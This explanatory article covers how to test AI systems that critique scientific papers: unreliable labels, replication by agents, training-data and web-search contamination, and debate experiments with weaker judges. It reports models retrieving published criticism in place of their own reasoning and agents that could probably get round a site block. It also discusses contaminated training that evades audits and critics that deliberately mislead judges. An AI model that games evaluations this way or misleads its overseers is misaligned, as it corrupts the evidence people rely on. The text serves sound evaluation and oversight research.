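Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that some authors had already checked their drafts with AI and corrected the mistakes. Over a quarter of arXiv papers in August and September acknowledged using AI. He also suggests that some of the newer work is partly AI-generated, and that models may be worse at spotting errors in AI-generated arguments. Differences in subject or length between the two groups of papers could also have contributed.

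If authors are correcting their mistakes, the papers have improved, but if the critic misses errors in AI-written arguments, it has become less useful just as more of the work needs checking. An experimenter could find out which explanation is right by planting the same kinds of error in human-written and AI-written proofs and comparing the share that the critic catches in each.

Some counterexamples are also hard to check. In May 2026, ChatGPT disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The argument relies on a deep theorem in number theory. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena, 2026) recounts that the announcement came with statements from mathematicians who had checked the argument and believed it. Most other people had to rely on their word at that point.

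### Formal proofs as labels

A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, removes much of this dependence on experts because a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. By late June 2026, an OpenAI mathematician had used a newer model to produce such a proof of the unit distance result.

A critic can support an objection by proving in Lean that a lemma is false. If someone instead proves the lemma, any objection that it is false is wrong, but the paper's own proof of it could still be faulty.

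*OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests AI on 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, and relies on AI evaluators that may make the same errors. It lists formal proofs and reproduced calculations among the ways to strengthen a result.

The computer checks the formal statement, but not whether it means the same as the statement in the paper. Suppose a paper uses the identity (a − b) + b = a. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. If a critic translates a and b as natural numbers, the identity fails for a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side equals 3. The critic would then have a computer-checked refutation of a claim that isn't in the paper.

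*Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of 68 open problems stated in Lean. A Google project had already written 50 of the statements, and Epoch AI had AI translate the other 18. Epoch AI warns that those 18 may still contain errors, although they are fairly simple and have passed an initial review. Translating a lemma from a research paper can be much harder, since the lemma may depend on pages of definitions. The judge doesn't have to follow a proof that Lean has checked, but does need to understand both the paper's statement and its translation.

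Castillo-Ramirez considers formalising every paper slow, expensive and usually unnecessary. Formalising a single disputed step would take less work, and critics could reserve it for objections that a judge can't confirm by hand.

### When the expert's answer was wrong

Direct checks can also correct mistakes by the experts who supply the labels. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. Each has a hard-to-guess answer, and the researchers converted symbolic answers to numbers so that a program could grade them.

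GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have made errors on several problems, but a closer check with the specialists found subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in each of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

An answer that contradicts an expert's solution is in effect an objection to it. If Chandra and colleagues had treated the original solutions as final, they would have marked several valid objections as false alarms. They could resolve the disagreements because each problem had a definite answer that people could work out again.

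This kind of review can miss an error that the model and the expert both make, because their answers agree and nobody has a reason to look again. Such errors are probably rare when the answer is hard to guess, but both could rely on the same faulty formula from the literature.

Wrong labels are common in other physics benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 308 apparent model errors from six benchmarks:

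- In 194 cases, the question or the reference solution was defective.
- In 95 cases, the model's answer was correct but the grader had rejected it.
- In 19 cases, the model was wrong.

One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. In another case, the question didn't specify a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. For four of the benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. Such questions are especially likely to have faulty labels, so the 19 out of 308 doesn't mean that 94% of all low marks are mistaken. The result is still a good reason to recheck the label whenever a strong critic appears to have failed.

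### The checker that flagged 99.2% of papers

Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-5 checker also checked only for mistakes with a clear right answer. One model listed possible mistakes in a paper, and another removed those it classified as false positives. The system flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 published AI papers, or 99.2%.

That is the share of papers flagged, not the share with a confirmed mistake. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* points out that the 83.2% precision in the researchers' manual check doesn't measure how common errors are across all 2,500 papers either.

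Even so, most of the papers probably contain a mistake. If only half of all flags were right, independently of one another, a paper with five flags would have a 97% chance of containing at least one mistake. But if nearly every paper has a mistake, knowing that a paper has one is of little use to an overseer, who needs to know which mistakes affect the results.

The checker was less reliable at judging which mistakes were potentially substantive. Among the confirmed mistakes, it put 76 in that category and the human reviewers put 86, but only 62 were on both lists. Someone who read only the checker's list would have missed 24 of the reviewers' 86.

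Bianchi and colleagues also tested the checker's recall by planting 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. It found 60% of the errors on average, doing best on mathematics and formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

Some of the checker's objections are easy for an outsider to check. One paper describes a dataset as having 30 million pairs of items, and the checker objected that it has about 0.3 million. Anyone can look up the size. Another objection concerns a proof which concludes that two graphs have the same nodes because a function gives the same output for both. The checker pointed out that equal outputs show only that the collections of values are equal. Confirming this requires some mathematics. The checker didn't give a pair of graphs on which the step fails, and requiring one would make the objection much easier to judge.

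### Re-running an analysis

A critic can check a paper based on data by repeating its analysis. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from economics. In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff linked public debt above 90% of GDP to sharply lower growth, and their paper became central to debates about austerity. A later reanalysis found a spreadsheet error, missing observations and an unusual way of weighting countries. Correcting these problems substantially weakened the result.

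Anyone who opens the spreadsheet can confirm the error in it. Re-running the analysis with a different weighting shows how much the choice affects the result, but not which weighting is right.

A critic can sometimes show, without the data, that a reported number is impossible. Suppose 20 people answer a question with whole numbers from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. Their answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and 70 gives 3.50, so no set of answers gives 3.47. Kubota and colleagues mention a tool called GRIM that performs this check. It can expose a typing error or invented data, but doesn't show which.

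When the critic reanalyses the data, a different result is often weak evidence against the paper. For each of 180 studies, Holtdirk and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a claim, the paper and the data, and had it write and run its own code five times. It produced no usable effect size for 11 studies. Among the other 169, it reached the original conclusion in 80%, but its average effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in only 24%. For some studies the original data weren't available, so it used data from a replication, which would be expected to give a different number.

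Human analysts had also reanalysed 82 of these studies.

| Agreement with the original study | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect within 0.05 standard deviations | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 standard deviations | 65% | 66% |

Claude's higher agreement doesn't mean it was more accurate. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that Claude's instructions kept it closer to the paper, while the human analysts could choose their own defensible methods. If Claude had objected whenever its result differed from the paper's by more than 0.05, it would have objected to 60% of these studies. A human analyst using the same rule would have objected to 72%. Many of those objections would have reflected reasonable differences in method.

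Claude also recovered the published effect almost as often when it had only the abstract (22%) as when it had the whole paper (24%). Its analyses may therefore have depended more on its own choices than on the paper's methods, which makes it harder to attribute a mismatch with the published result to a flaw in the paper.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., 2026) provides a useful control. The researchers chose 48 social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced with the authors' code. They gave AI agents the original data and a description of the methods, and had them write new code. They hid the results because agents in earlier trials had often copied them.

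The three best agents matched the sign of the published coefficients about 85% to 91% of the time. The published numbers were known to follow from the authors' code, so a critic that treated every reversed sign as an error in those numbers would have wrongly flagged about 9% to 15% of the coefficients. Kohler and colleagues traced most mismatches to papers that described their methods incompletely or incorrectly, and fewer to the agents' own mistakes. In many of these cases, a critic could have validly objected that the paper didn't explain its analysis properly, but not that the result was wrong.

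Agents can also help with replication on new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 39 claims from SCORE, the large replication project in the social sciences. Human teams had found that 20 of the claims met the criteria for replication and 19 did not, so an agent that confirmed every claim would be right about half the time. The benchmark also grades 3,128 steps, from extracting the claim to interpreting the results. Agents designed and ran analyses well but had trouble finding suitable new data.

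According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), agents must record their plan before running the analysis. This makes it harder for an agent to try several methods and report only the one that contradicts the paper. The center is now developing a benchmark to test whether results hold under other reasonable analyses of the same data, the kind of question Reinhart and Rogoff's weighting raises.

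### Re-running machine-learning papers

Machine-learning papers seem well suited to this kind of check because many come with code. In July 2026, an American research-auditing company had AI agents try to reproduce the results of all 168 papers selected for oral presentation at ICML, according to *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程浅, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Ninety-two of the papers had at least five claims that the agents could test. They reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight.

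The article, which doesn't name the company, goes too far in describing the remaining 58 of the 92 papers as impossible to reproduce. The agents failed for several reasons, including missing files and incompatible software versions, and four papers depended on models that are no longer available. These problems make the papers harder to check, but they don't show that the results are wrong.

Some of the audit's other findings are much better evidence. One paper's method was advertised as training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%. Anyone with the files can count the parameters. In another paper, a table relies on an AI judge that isn't in the released code.

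The AI company Hugging Face organised a larger, public effort, described in *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). Participants chose a paper, had a coding agent test its claims, and published a log of the experiments, simplifications and failures. An automated judge then assessed each log.

*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 participants submitted 6,816 logs on 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single re-run is not a reliable label.

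Computing costs also limit re-runs. Hugging Face offered the first 750 eligible participants $20 each in computing credit, far less than many of the original experiments would have cost. One team was rightly cautious in concluding that a paper's claimed 18% improvement "does not reproduce at reduced scale", since a method may help only with more data or longer training. A failed small-scale test is a reason to run the full experiment, but can't replace it.

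### Objections with no direct check

A re-run tests the computation, not the design of the study. In the earlier example, an exercise meant to make people think about conflicting goals may instead have put them in a bad mood. Re-running the analysis would produce the published number either way. Kubota and colleagues also point out that correct code doesn't make results from invented data valid.

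Results from theoretical physics suggest that tools help models much more with calculations than with concepts. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on physics research, compares 209 pairs of answers that models gave with and without tools. Calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 with tools, while conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. An AI critic that can run code may have the same weakness and produce a correct calculation that doesn't address the paper's claim.

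Critics can turn some objections about a study's design into ones that a judge can test. If a few unusual countries may be driving a result, a critic can remove them and report what happens. If the analysis leaves out an important variable that was collected, the critic can add it. But no calculation on the existing data will show how people would have behaved with a different control group, or whether a questionnaire measures what its authors think it measures.

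Scoring only the objections that can be checked directly gives experimenters more reliable labels but leaves out many of the objections that matter most in empirical research. Training a critic on those scores would also encourage it to report a wrong subscript and ignore a badly chosen control group. Experimenters can reduce this problem by requiring a check wherever one is possible and scoring the remaining objections separately, using expert judgement or new data.

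## When the critic already knows what happened to the paper

A critic may identify the flaw in a retracted paper by working through the argument, or because the retraction notice was in its training data. The objection can be the same in both cases, but only working through the argument would help with new work, for which no notice exists. A test is contaminated if the critic has seen the paper's label or discussion that reveals it.

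### How labels leak

Training data can contain retraction notices, corrections, replication reports, published peer reviews and blog posts about a paper. Discussion can reveal a problem before there is an official notice. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists an article that links critical social media posts to retractions.

A critic with web access can look up a paper's known errors. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tested AI models on four economics papers containing errors that Toda had helped identify or correct. One was a 2018 paper on stock-price bubbles. Gemini 3.5 Flash defended it until Toda pointed out a contradiction, then found Toda's website and the published criticism. Claude Opus 4.8 raised the right objection before it searched the web and summarised the published dispute. An experimenter who saw only the final answers might credit both models with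 finding the problem.

A critic can also find an error by comparing a paper with its corrected version. Similarly, if the error was planted in a public paper, a critic that has seen the original may notice the altered passage without understanding why it is wrong.

Sometimes a paper's file states that the paper was retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, assembled about 34,000 supposedly unretracted articles but accidentally included three retracted ones, whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". When three models read the full texts, they called these articles retracted in eight of nine answers.

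### What models remember about retractions

The main part of Thelwall's study covered 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them about nine months or more before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each article's title and abstract and asked whether a journal had retracted it. The models ran offline, so they could not look up the answer.

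In a follow-up test, the same models were asked whether the articles in the larger, unretracted collection contained "clear errors" in their methods. The last column gives the lowest and highest shares among the eight journals in that collection, counting only usable answers.

| Model | Retracted articles recognised | Unretracted articles said to have "clear errors" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) | 58–95% |
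| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) | 97–100% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) | 58–86% |

Gemma reported clear errors in nearly every article, although the prompt told the models to leave out errors they were unsure about. Thelwall checked some of these claims in 30 articles. Some were wrong and others were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two articles had plausible problems, and those were too complex for Thelwall to be sure they were real.

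The models very rarely claimed that an unretracted article had been retracted. When given the full texts, they did so 55 times in about 49,000 usable answers. Thelwall infers that these false claims are unlikely to come from the models finding errors. A model that called an article retracted whenever it found a clear error would have called most of the collection retracted.

The models' correct claims probably come from training data. All three models recognised the same 14 articles, compared with about 0.5 articles expected by chance. But the models may also have guessed from the abstracts that certain sensational findings hadn't held up. Their explanations were usually wrong. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, while the official notice cites the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

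Leaked labels are a bigger problem for tests that score a verdict on the whole paper than for tests that require the specific error. A critic that vaguely remembers a retraction can correctly call the paper unsound, but it still has to find the error to pass the second kind of test. If it also remembers the error, its recall can rise a lot. For example, suppose a critic can find 30% of errors by reading and remembers the published error in 18% of papers, independently of whether it could find that error by reading. Its recall would be about 43%.

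The low recognition rates are only mildly reassuring, because the models were much smaller than the best critics. They also often answered that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction, as if they had been asked only about the text. A different prompt might have raised the rates.

Training can also bias a critic in favour of a bad paper, because the data include the paper and later work that cites it favourably. In an earlier study, Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise discredited articles, 30 times each. According to Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted*, ChatGPT never mentioned a retraction and rated 190 of the articles highly. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a smaller model, OLMo-3-7B, confidently repeating a claim that later work had invalidated.

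### Papers newer than the training data

The usual defence is to test a critic on papers that appeared after its training data ended. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, which introduces the SPOT benchmark, includes only papers too recent for GPT-4o's training data. But GPT-4o was used only to help build the benchmark, and several of the ten models tested were newer.

This protection also expires. When Jayaram and colleagues published their test of Gemini 3.1 Pro on part of SPOT in June 2026, the benchmark had been public for a year, so the model may have seen the answers in training.

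A developer's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what a model has seen, because, as *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out, it does not list every document in the training data. The paper compared GPT-4.1's forecasts for periods before and after the cutoff and found a difference of 1.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from −5 to +9. Even a precise result would have been hard to interpret, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty. Kohler and colleagues ran a similar check on their reproduction agents with five papers from before the cutoff and five from after, enough to detect only a very large effect.

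Publication dates can mislead too, because papers often circulate earlier as preprints. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) collected about 25,000 papers dated 2024 or 2025 and removed those with similar arXiv versions from before 2024. A manual check of 200 of the remaining papers found one (0.5%) with an earlier public version that this filter had missed.

Labels also circulate early. Toda's cleanest test used a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by Jean Tirole. A journal published the correction in May 2026, and Toda tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro later that month with its memory and web search turned off. The model eventually produced a valid counterexample that differed from the published one, and Toda is "reasonably confident" that the model constructed it.

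However, a working-paper version of the correction had been online since July 2025. The model's counterexample also used a family of functions whose simplest case behaves like the published function near zero. The best evidence against contamination is that the model first called Tirole's result correct and questioned the faulty step only after Toda pointed to it. If it had memorized the correction, it would probably have mentioned the problem sooner.

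ChatGPT did much better on a 1992 paper that was corrected in 2023. It found the error after one general request to check the proof, and supplied a proof that Toda considers more elegant than the published correction. The error may have been easier to find, or the model may have learned about it in training, and two papers are not enough to tell which.

### Blocking the search

Kim and colleagues removed nature.com, researchsquare.com, springer.com and springerlink.com from their AI reviewers' search results and told the agents not to retrieve material from those sites. This blocked the most obvious sources of the published papers and their reviews, but not copies in university repositories, news reports or discussions elsewhere. The filter applied only to the search tool. The agents also had a command line and instructions to download datasets when necessary, so they could probably have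 reached the blocked sites another way.

Blocking also can't remove reviews from a model's training data. Journals published all 82 papers and their reviews between January 2020 and October 2025, and the researchers ran the AI reviewers in December 2025. The AI reviewers' training data may therefore have included some of the reviews they were compared with. In nine comments, experts complained that an AI reviewer had cited evidence that appeared only after the preprint. That is unfair to the authors, and it shows that later information got into the AI reviews.

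Just telling a tool not to use a source is an even weaker safeguard. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared literature reviews by six AI tools with a published review that the tools were told not to use. The tools seemed to comply, but the researchers could not know whether the underlying models had trained on that review.

### Testing the critic's memory

Researchers can also test a model's prior knowledge directly. Holtdirk and colleagues gave the model they were testing a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged a study as potentially contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published result. Their findings were largely the same after they accounted for possible contamination. A critic could be tested similarly by giving it only a paper's title and authors and asking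 what is wrong with the paper.

Such a test can flag a lucky guess and miss knowledge that the model uses but doesn't report. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) shows a subtler sign of contamination. It had several systems propose research questions in astronomy as if from an earlier date, then compared the questions with papers from 2021 to 2026. Questions from a language model used without any special method were closer to the later papers (a similarity of 0.732) than those from any other system (0.593 to 0.668). But later research had not fully answered any of the model's questions. The model had apparently picked up the vocabulary of later work but not specific results. Experimenters could similarly check whether a critic's objections use terms that became common only after the paper appeared.

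A stronger design combines date restrictions with a memory test. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) uses fixed versions of 363 finance papers from 2024 conferences and a model that could not have seen the journals' later decisions, and it tests separately for leakage.

An experimenter can also remove the title and authors, rename the variables or paraphrase the paper, so that the critic is less likely to recognise it. In *CleanScore* (2026), however, researchers deliberately trained a model on test questions from an ordinary benchmark, which raised its score by 49 percentage points. The model then answered all 100 of the original questions correctly and 98 of 100 rewritten ones, so an audit comparing the two scores missed the contamination completely. A paraphrased proof with the same flaw may be just as recognisable as the original, and heavier changes risk removing the error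 or adding new ones.

### Predicting before the answer exists

The most reliable defence is to record the critic's output before anyone knows the outcome. The replication-forecasting contest did this, and so did Chakravorti and colleagues, who ran their prediction markets before the results of the 30 SCORE replications they tested were published. But each set of outcomes can be used this way only once. A review of their study on PREreview, a preprint review site, notes that the replication results are now public, so any attempt to repeat the experiment would be contaminated.

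Old papers have had time to accumulate corrections, retractions and replications, which the critic may have already seen. This is less of a risk with new papers, but most of their errors are still unknown. Tirole's paper, for example, went uncorrected for about 41 years. When The New York Times (2026) reported on SCORE in April 2026, even the newest papers in the project were more than seven years old.

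Old papers are still useful for showing what a critic can't do. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether models can recognise weak research proposals, makes this argument about its own results. A model that had memorised reviewers' verdicts should have found the weak proposals more easily, so contamination is unlikely to explain why models missed them. High scores on old papers need much more scrutiny than low ones, because memorisation could have raised them.

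### A forward-dated test

A forward-dated test would apply the same principle to objections. The experimenter chooses a large set of papers soon after they first appear, has the critic write a fixed number of objections to each, and seals them, for example by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. The code doesn't reveal the objections, but changing a single character of the file changes the code, so anyone can later verify that the objections are the originals.

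The experimenter also has to set the scoring rules and the follow-up period in advance. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) is a partial model. It developed its reviewing method on 380 papers, froze the method and the analysis, and then ran the final test once on 271 unseen papers. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which tests whether AI reviews predict a paper's citations, acknowledges that a strict test would need to preset its cutoffs and follow papers first made public afterwards for a fixed time.

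Keeping objections secret matters because authors who read one may correct their paper, and that correction would label the paper as flawed. The critic would then get credit for an error that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The correction would still be good evidence that the objection was right, but the labeled papers would no longer be a sample of known errors independent of the critic. However, keeping a serious objection to a medical study secret for years would be hard to justify, so the experimenter could disclose urgent objections and score those papers separately.

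### How many papers it would take

Most papers in such a test would never receive a label. The number needed is roughly

papers = labels wanted / (share retracted × share of retractions with a checkable error × share arriving during follow-up)

With 100 labelled errors, the margin of error on a recall of 50% is about ten percentage points. Suppose that journals eventually retract 0.2% of papers, in line with the current yearly rate, and that a fifth of those retractions identify an error visible in the paper. That fifth is probably optimistic, since many notices give little detail. If half the retractions arrive during follow-up, the test needs

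100 / (0.002 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 500,000 papers

Waiting for half the retractions could take more than four years at the slowest publishers.

The estimate for preprints is similar. WithdrarXiv-Check found 1,225 usable withdrawals when arXiv held about 2.6 million papers, or one in about 2,100. Collecting 100 withdrawals would take about 210,000 preprints if all of them arrived in time, and 420,000 if half did. Corrections would add labels and usually arrive sooner. If they outnumbered retractions by nearly two to one, as in SPOT, including them would reduce the number of papers needed from 500,000 to about 180,000.

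The AI reviews would be affordable. The AAAI-26 system cost less than $1 per paper, so 500,000 reviews would cost under $500,000. But at the rates assumed above, AAAI-26's 22,977 submissions would produce only about five usable labels.

An experimenter could avoid most of this work by keeping an unchanged copy of the critic instead of sealing its objections. If an open-weight model's files date from before a paper appeared, the model cannot have learned the paper's fate. The experimenter can wait for retractions, then run the old model offline on the retracted papers and a few hundred similar ones that have not been retracted. It would still take hundreds of thousands of new papers to produce enough retractions, but the critic would have to read only a small fraction of them. However, the results would describe a model several years out of date. For a closed model, which the developer may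 change or withdraw, sealing the objections is safer.

Commissioning replications would require far fewer papers, because every completed replication provides a label. By the earlier estimates for scoring changes in a judge's forecast, about 180 papers would be enough if the objections were highly informative, and nearly 800 if they were weaker. The experimenter should select the papers without seeing the objections, and the replication teams shouldn't see the objections either. The Center for Open Science's *From Open Science to AI* describes a related precaution for its planned comparison of people and AI agents, in which the human evaluators won't know which studies other researchers are testing.

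## Does the criticism help a weaker judge?

A critic may find errors that it could not have read about anywhere and still mislead the people who rely on it. For example, a critic might identify the fatal flaw in every flawed paper, giving it 100% recall, but also raise one convincing false objection to every sound paper. A judge who believes all its objections will reject every paper and won't learn which ones to trust.

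AI-generated criticism is useful for oversight only if it helps a judge who could not assess the paper alone make a better decision. Whether it does depends on the judge as well as the critic.

### An experiment on papers

To test this, an experimenter needs equal numbers of flawed and sound papers, and judges from outside the field. Corrected papers are a convenient source, because the original and the corrected version make a natural pair, as long as no judge sees both. The experimenter randomly assigns each judge to one of four conditions:

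- The judge works alone.
- The judge also reads a critic's objections.
- The judge reads the objections and a rebuttal, in which a second AI defends the paper against them.
- The judge reads misleading objections. The critic invents flaws in the sound papers, and in the flawed ones complains about harmless details to draw attention away from the real error.

All judges get the same total time, since objections might otherwise help only by making them spend longer on the paper. Each judge decides whether the paper is sound and names the flaw if they reject it, because a judge can correctly reject a paper on the basis of a false objection.

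The misleading objections are there because an overseer can't assume the critic is honest. If they persuade judges about as often as honest objections do, the judges are probably responding to how an objection sounds rather than whether it is true.

This is a sandwiching experiment that uses papers instead of exam questions. Researchers could first try the procedure on shorter material, such as the worked solutions in FindTheFlaws.

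### Why catching more errors is not enough

Suppose an experimenter runs the first three conditions on 50 flawed and 50 sound papers and gets these invented results.

| Condition | Flawed papers rejected | Sound papers rejected | Accuracy | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 60% | 75% |
| With objections | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% | 67% |
| With objections and rebuttals | 38 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 80% | 83% |

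The 70% accuracy with objections, for example, comes from 40 flawed papers correctly rejected and 30 sound ones correctly accepted.

With rebuttals, the judge catches 38 flawed papers instead of 40, but wrongly flags 12 fewer sound ones. An experimenter who counted only the flawed papers caught would miss this benefit and conclude that objections work best without rebuttals.

Even the rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% depends on half the papers being flawed. If the same judges assessed 1,000 papers, of which 100 were flawed, they would catch 30 of the flawed papers on their own, reject 90 sound ones and be right 84% of the time. With objections, they would catch 80 but also reject 360 sound papers, and their accuracy would fall to 62%. With rebuttals, it would be 83%, still below the 90% they would get by accepting every paper.

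Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but one is usually worse than the other. In this example, the objections let judges catch 50 more flawed papers but make them reject 270 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a flawed paper is at least 5.4 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. Most people would probably accept that trade if the paper is the main evidence that a new AI system is safe to release, but a journal editor might not. With rebuttals, the ratio only has to be about 1.2.

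An experiment with 100 judgements per condition would also be too small. A gap as large as that between 60% and 70% would arise by chance about one time in seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the experimenter would need about 350 judgements per condition.

### Early experiments with critiques

Research on critique started with the simpler question of whether it helps people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues had people look for flaws in summaries and showed some of them up to eight critiques written by a model. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that the writer had added deliberately. People with critiques found this flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them.

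The same writers judged whether each reported fault was real. They accepted 71% of the faults people reported with the help of critiques and 73% of those reported without it, so the critiques barely changed the proportion. But people who saw critiques reported more faults, both valid and invalid. The published figures imply about 0.39 invalid faults per summary with critiques and 0.23 without.

People with critiques also rated the model's summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 on average instead of 5.6. It's unclear whether the lower ratings were more accurate. All the summaries with a known answer contained a flaw, so the experiment could not measure how often critiques lead people to underrate a good summary.

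McAleese and colleagues tested whether CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic, helped contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. The contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could add their own comments and keep, edit or delete CriticGPT's, and they often deleted some. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they caught about as many real bugs and contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, so the contractors helped mainly by filtering out bad comments.

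In another test, McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem and a contractor read its critique, the contractor lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. A second person rating such answers without a critique did so in only 6% of cases.

The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Some contractors may also have believed a false critique. The researchers warn that critics can remove some human biases but introduce new ones that push all the ratings in the same direction.

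### When the judge is a weaker model

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a setup much closer to the full design, but with programming problems and visual puzzles instead of papers. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees and argues for its own view. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct.

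Elasky and colleagues compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution with no critic. They used 976 programming problems, which tests can grade, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solution has to match a hidden grid exactly. They scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising incorrect ones, so that a judge couldn't score well by approving everything.

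The table shows how many points debate added to the judge's score. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked (consultancy) | Judge checked (debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
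| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points. The gains for the last two pairs could easily be due to chance.

Unlike the other two pairs, the three that benefited had critics that recognised correct solutions better than the judge did without any arguments, and judges that checked what the critic wrote. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, because they appeared together and there were only five pairs. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable.

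Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. That is a much better result than in the invented example, where objections made judges reject 15 more sound papers. One likely reason is that the critic was free to agree with the proposer, which an AI that has to list a paper's faults can't do. When the critics in these debates made a mistake, they usually approved a wrong solution and rarely invented a flaw.

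Rebuttals may have made no difference because the critic rarely invented flaws, which left few false objections to expose. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. Critics of papers seem to raise more false objections, judging by what authors reported about Google's Paper Assistant Tool, so rebuttals could still help there.

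The judges in the three successful pairs scored within three points of their critics, so a judge who copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. Copying is fine when the critic is honest and competent, but the experiment did not include a critic that was trying to mislead.

### How much a judge should check

If judges have to check objections, they need to know how many checks to make. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a procedure in which a person tests an AI's claim through a series of small checks, rejects it as soon as one fails, and accepts it after enough have passed. Each extra check makes the person more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one, because the person may make a mistake or the AI may give an inadequate answer.

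Suppose each check exposes the error in a flawed paper 30% of the time and wrongly fails a sound paper 5% of the time, independently of the other checks. If a paper is rejected for failing any check, five checks reject 83% of flawed papers and 23% of sound ones, and ten reject 97% and 40%. In much the same way, a judge who investigates every objection and rejects the paper if any seems right will reject more flawed papers but also more sound ones as the list of objections grows.

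Smaller checks are easier, but splitting an argument into them creates other problems. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In a fact-checking study they also cite, explanations from a language model helped people work faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

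### When the judge is a person

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has no human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, tested both people and models as judges, and people recruited online made 507 of the decisions. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a pair of claims about little-known science or technology, one true and one false, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose between the claims before reading the debate and again afterwards.

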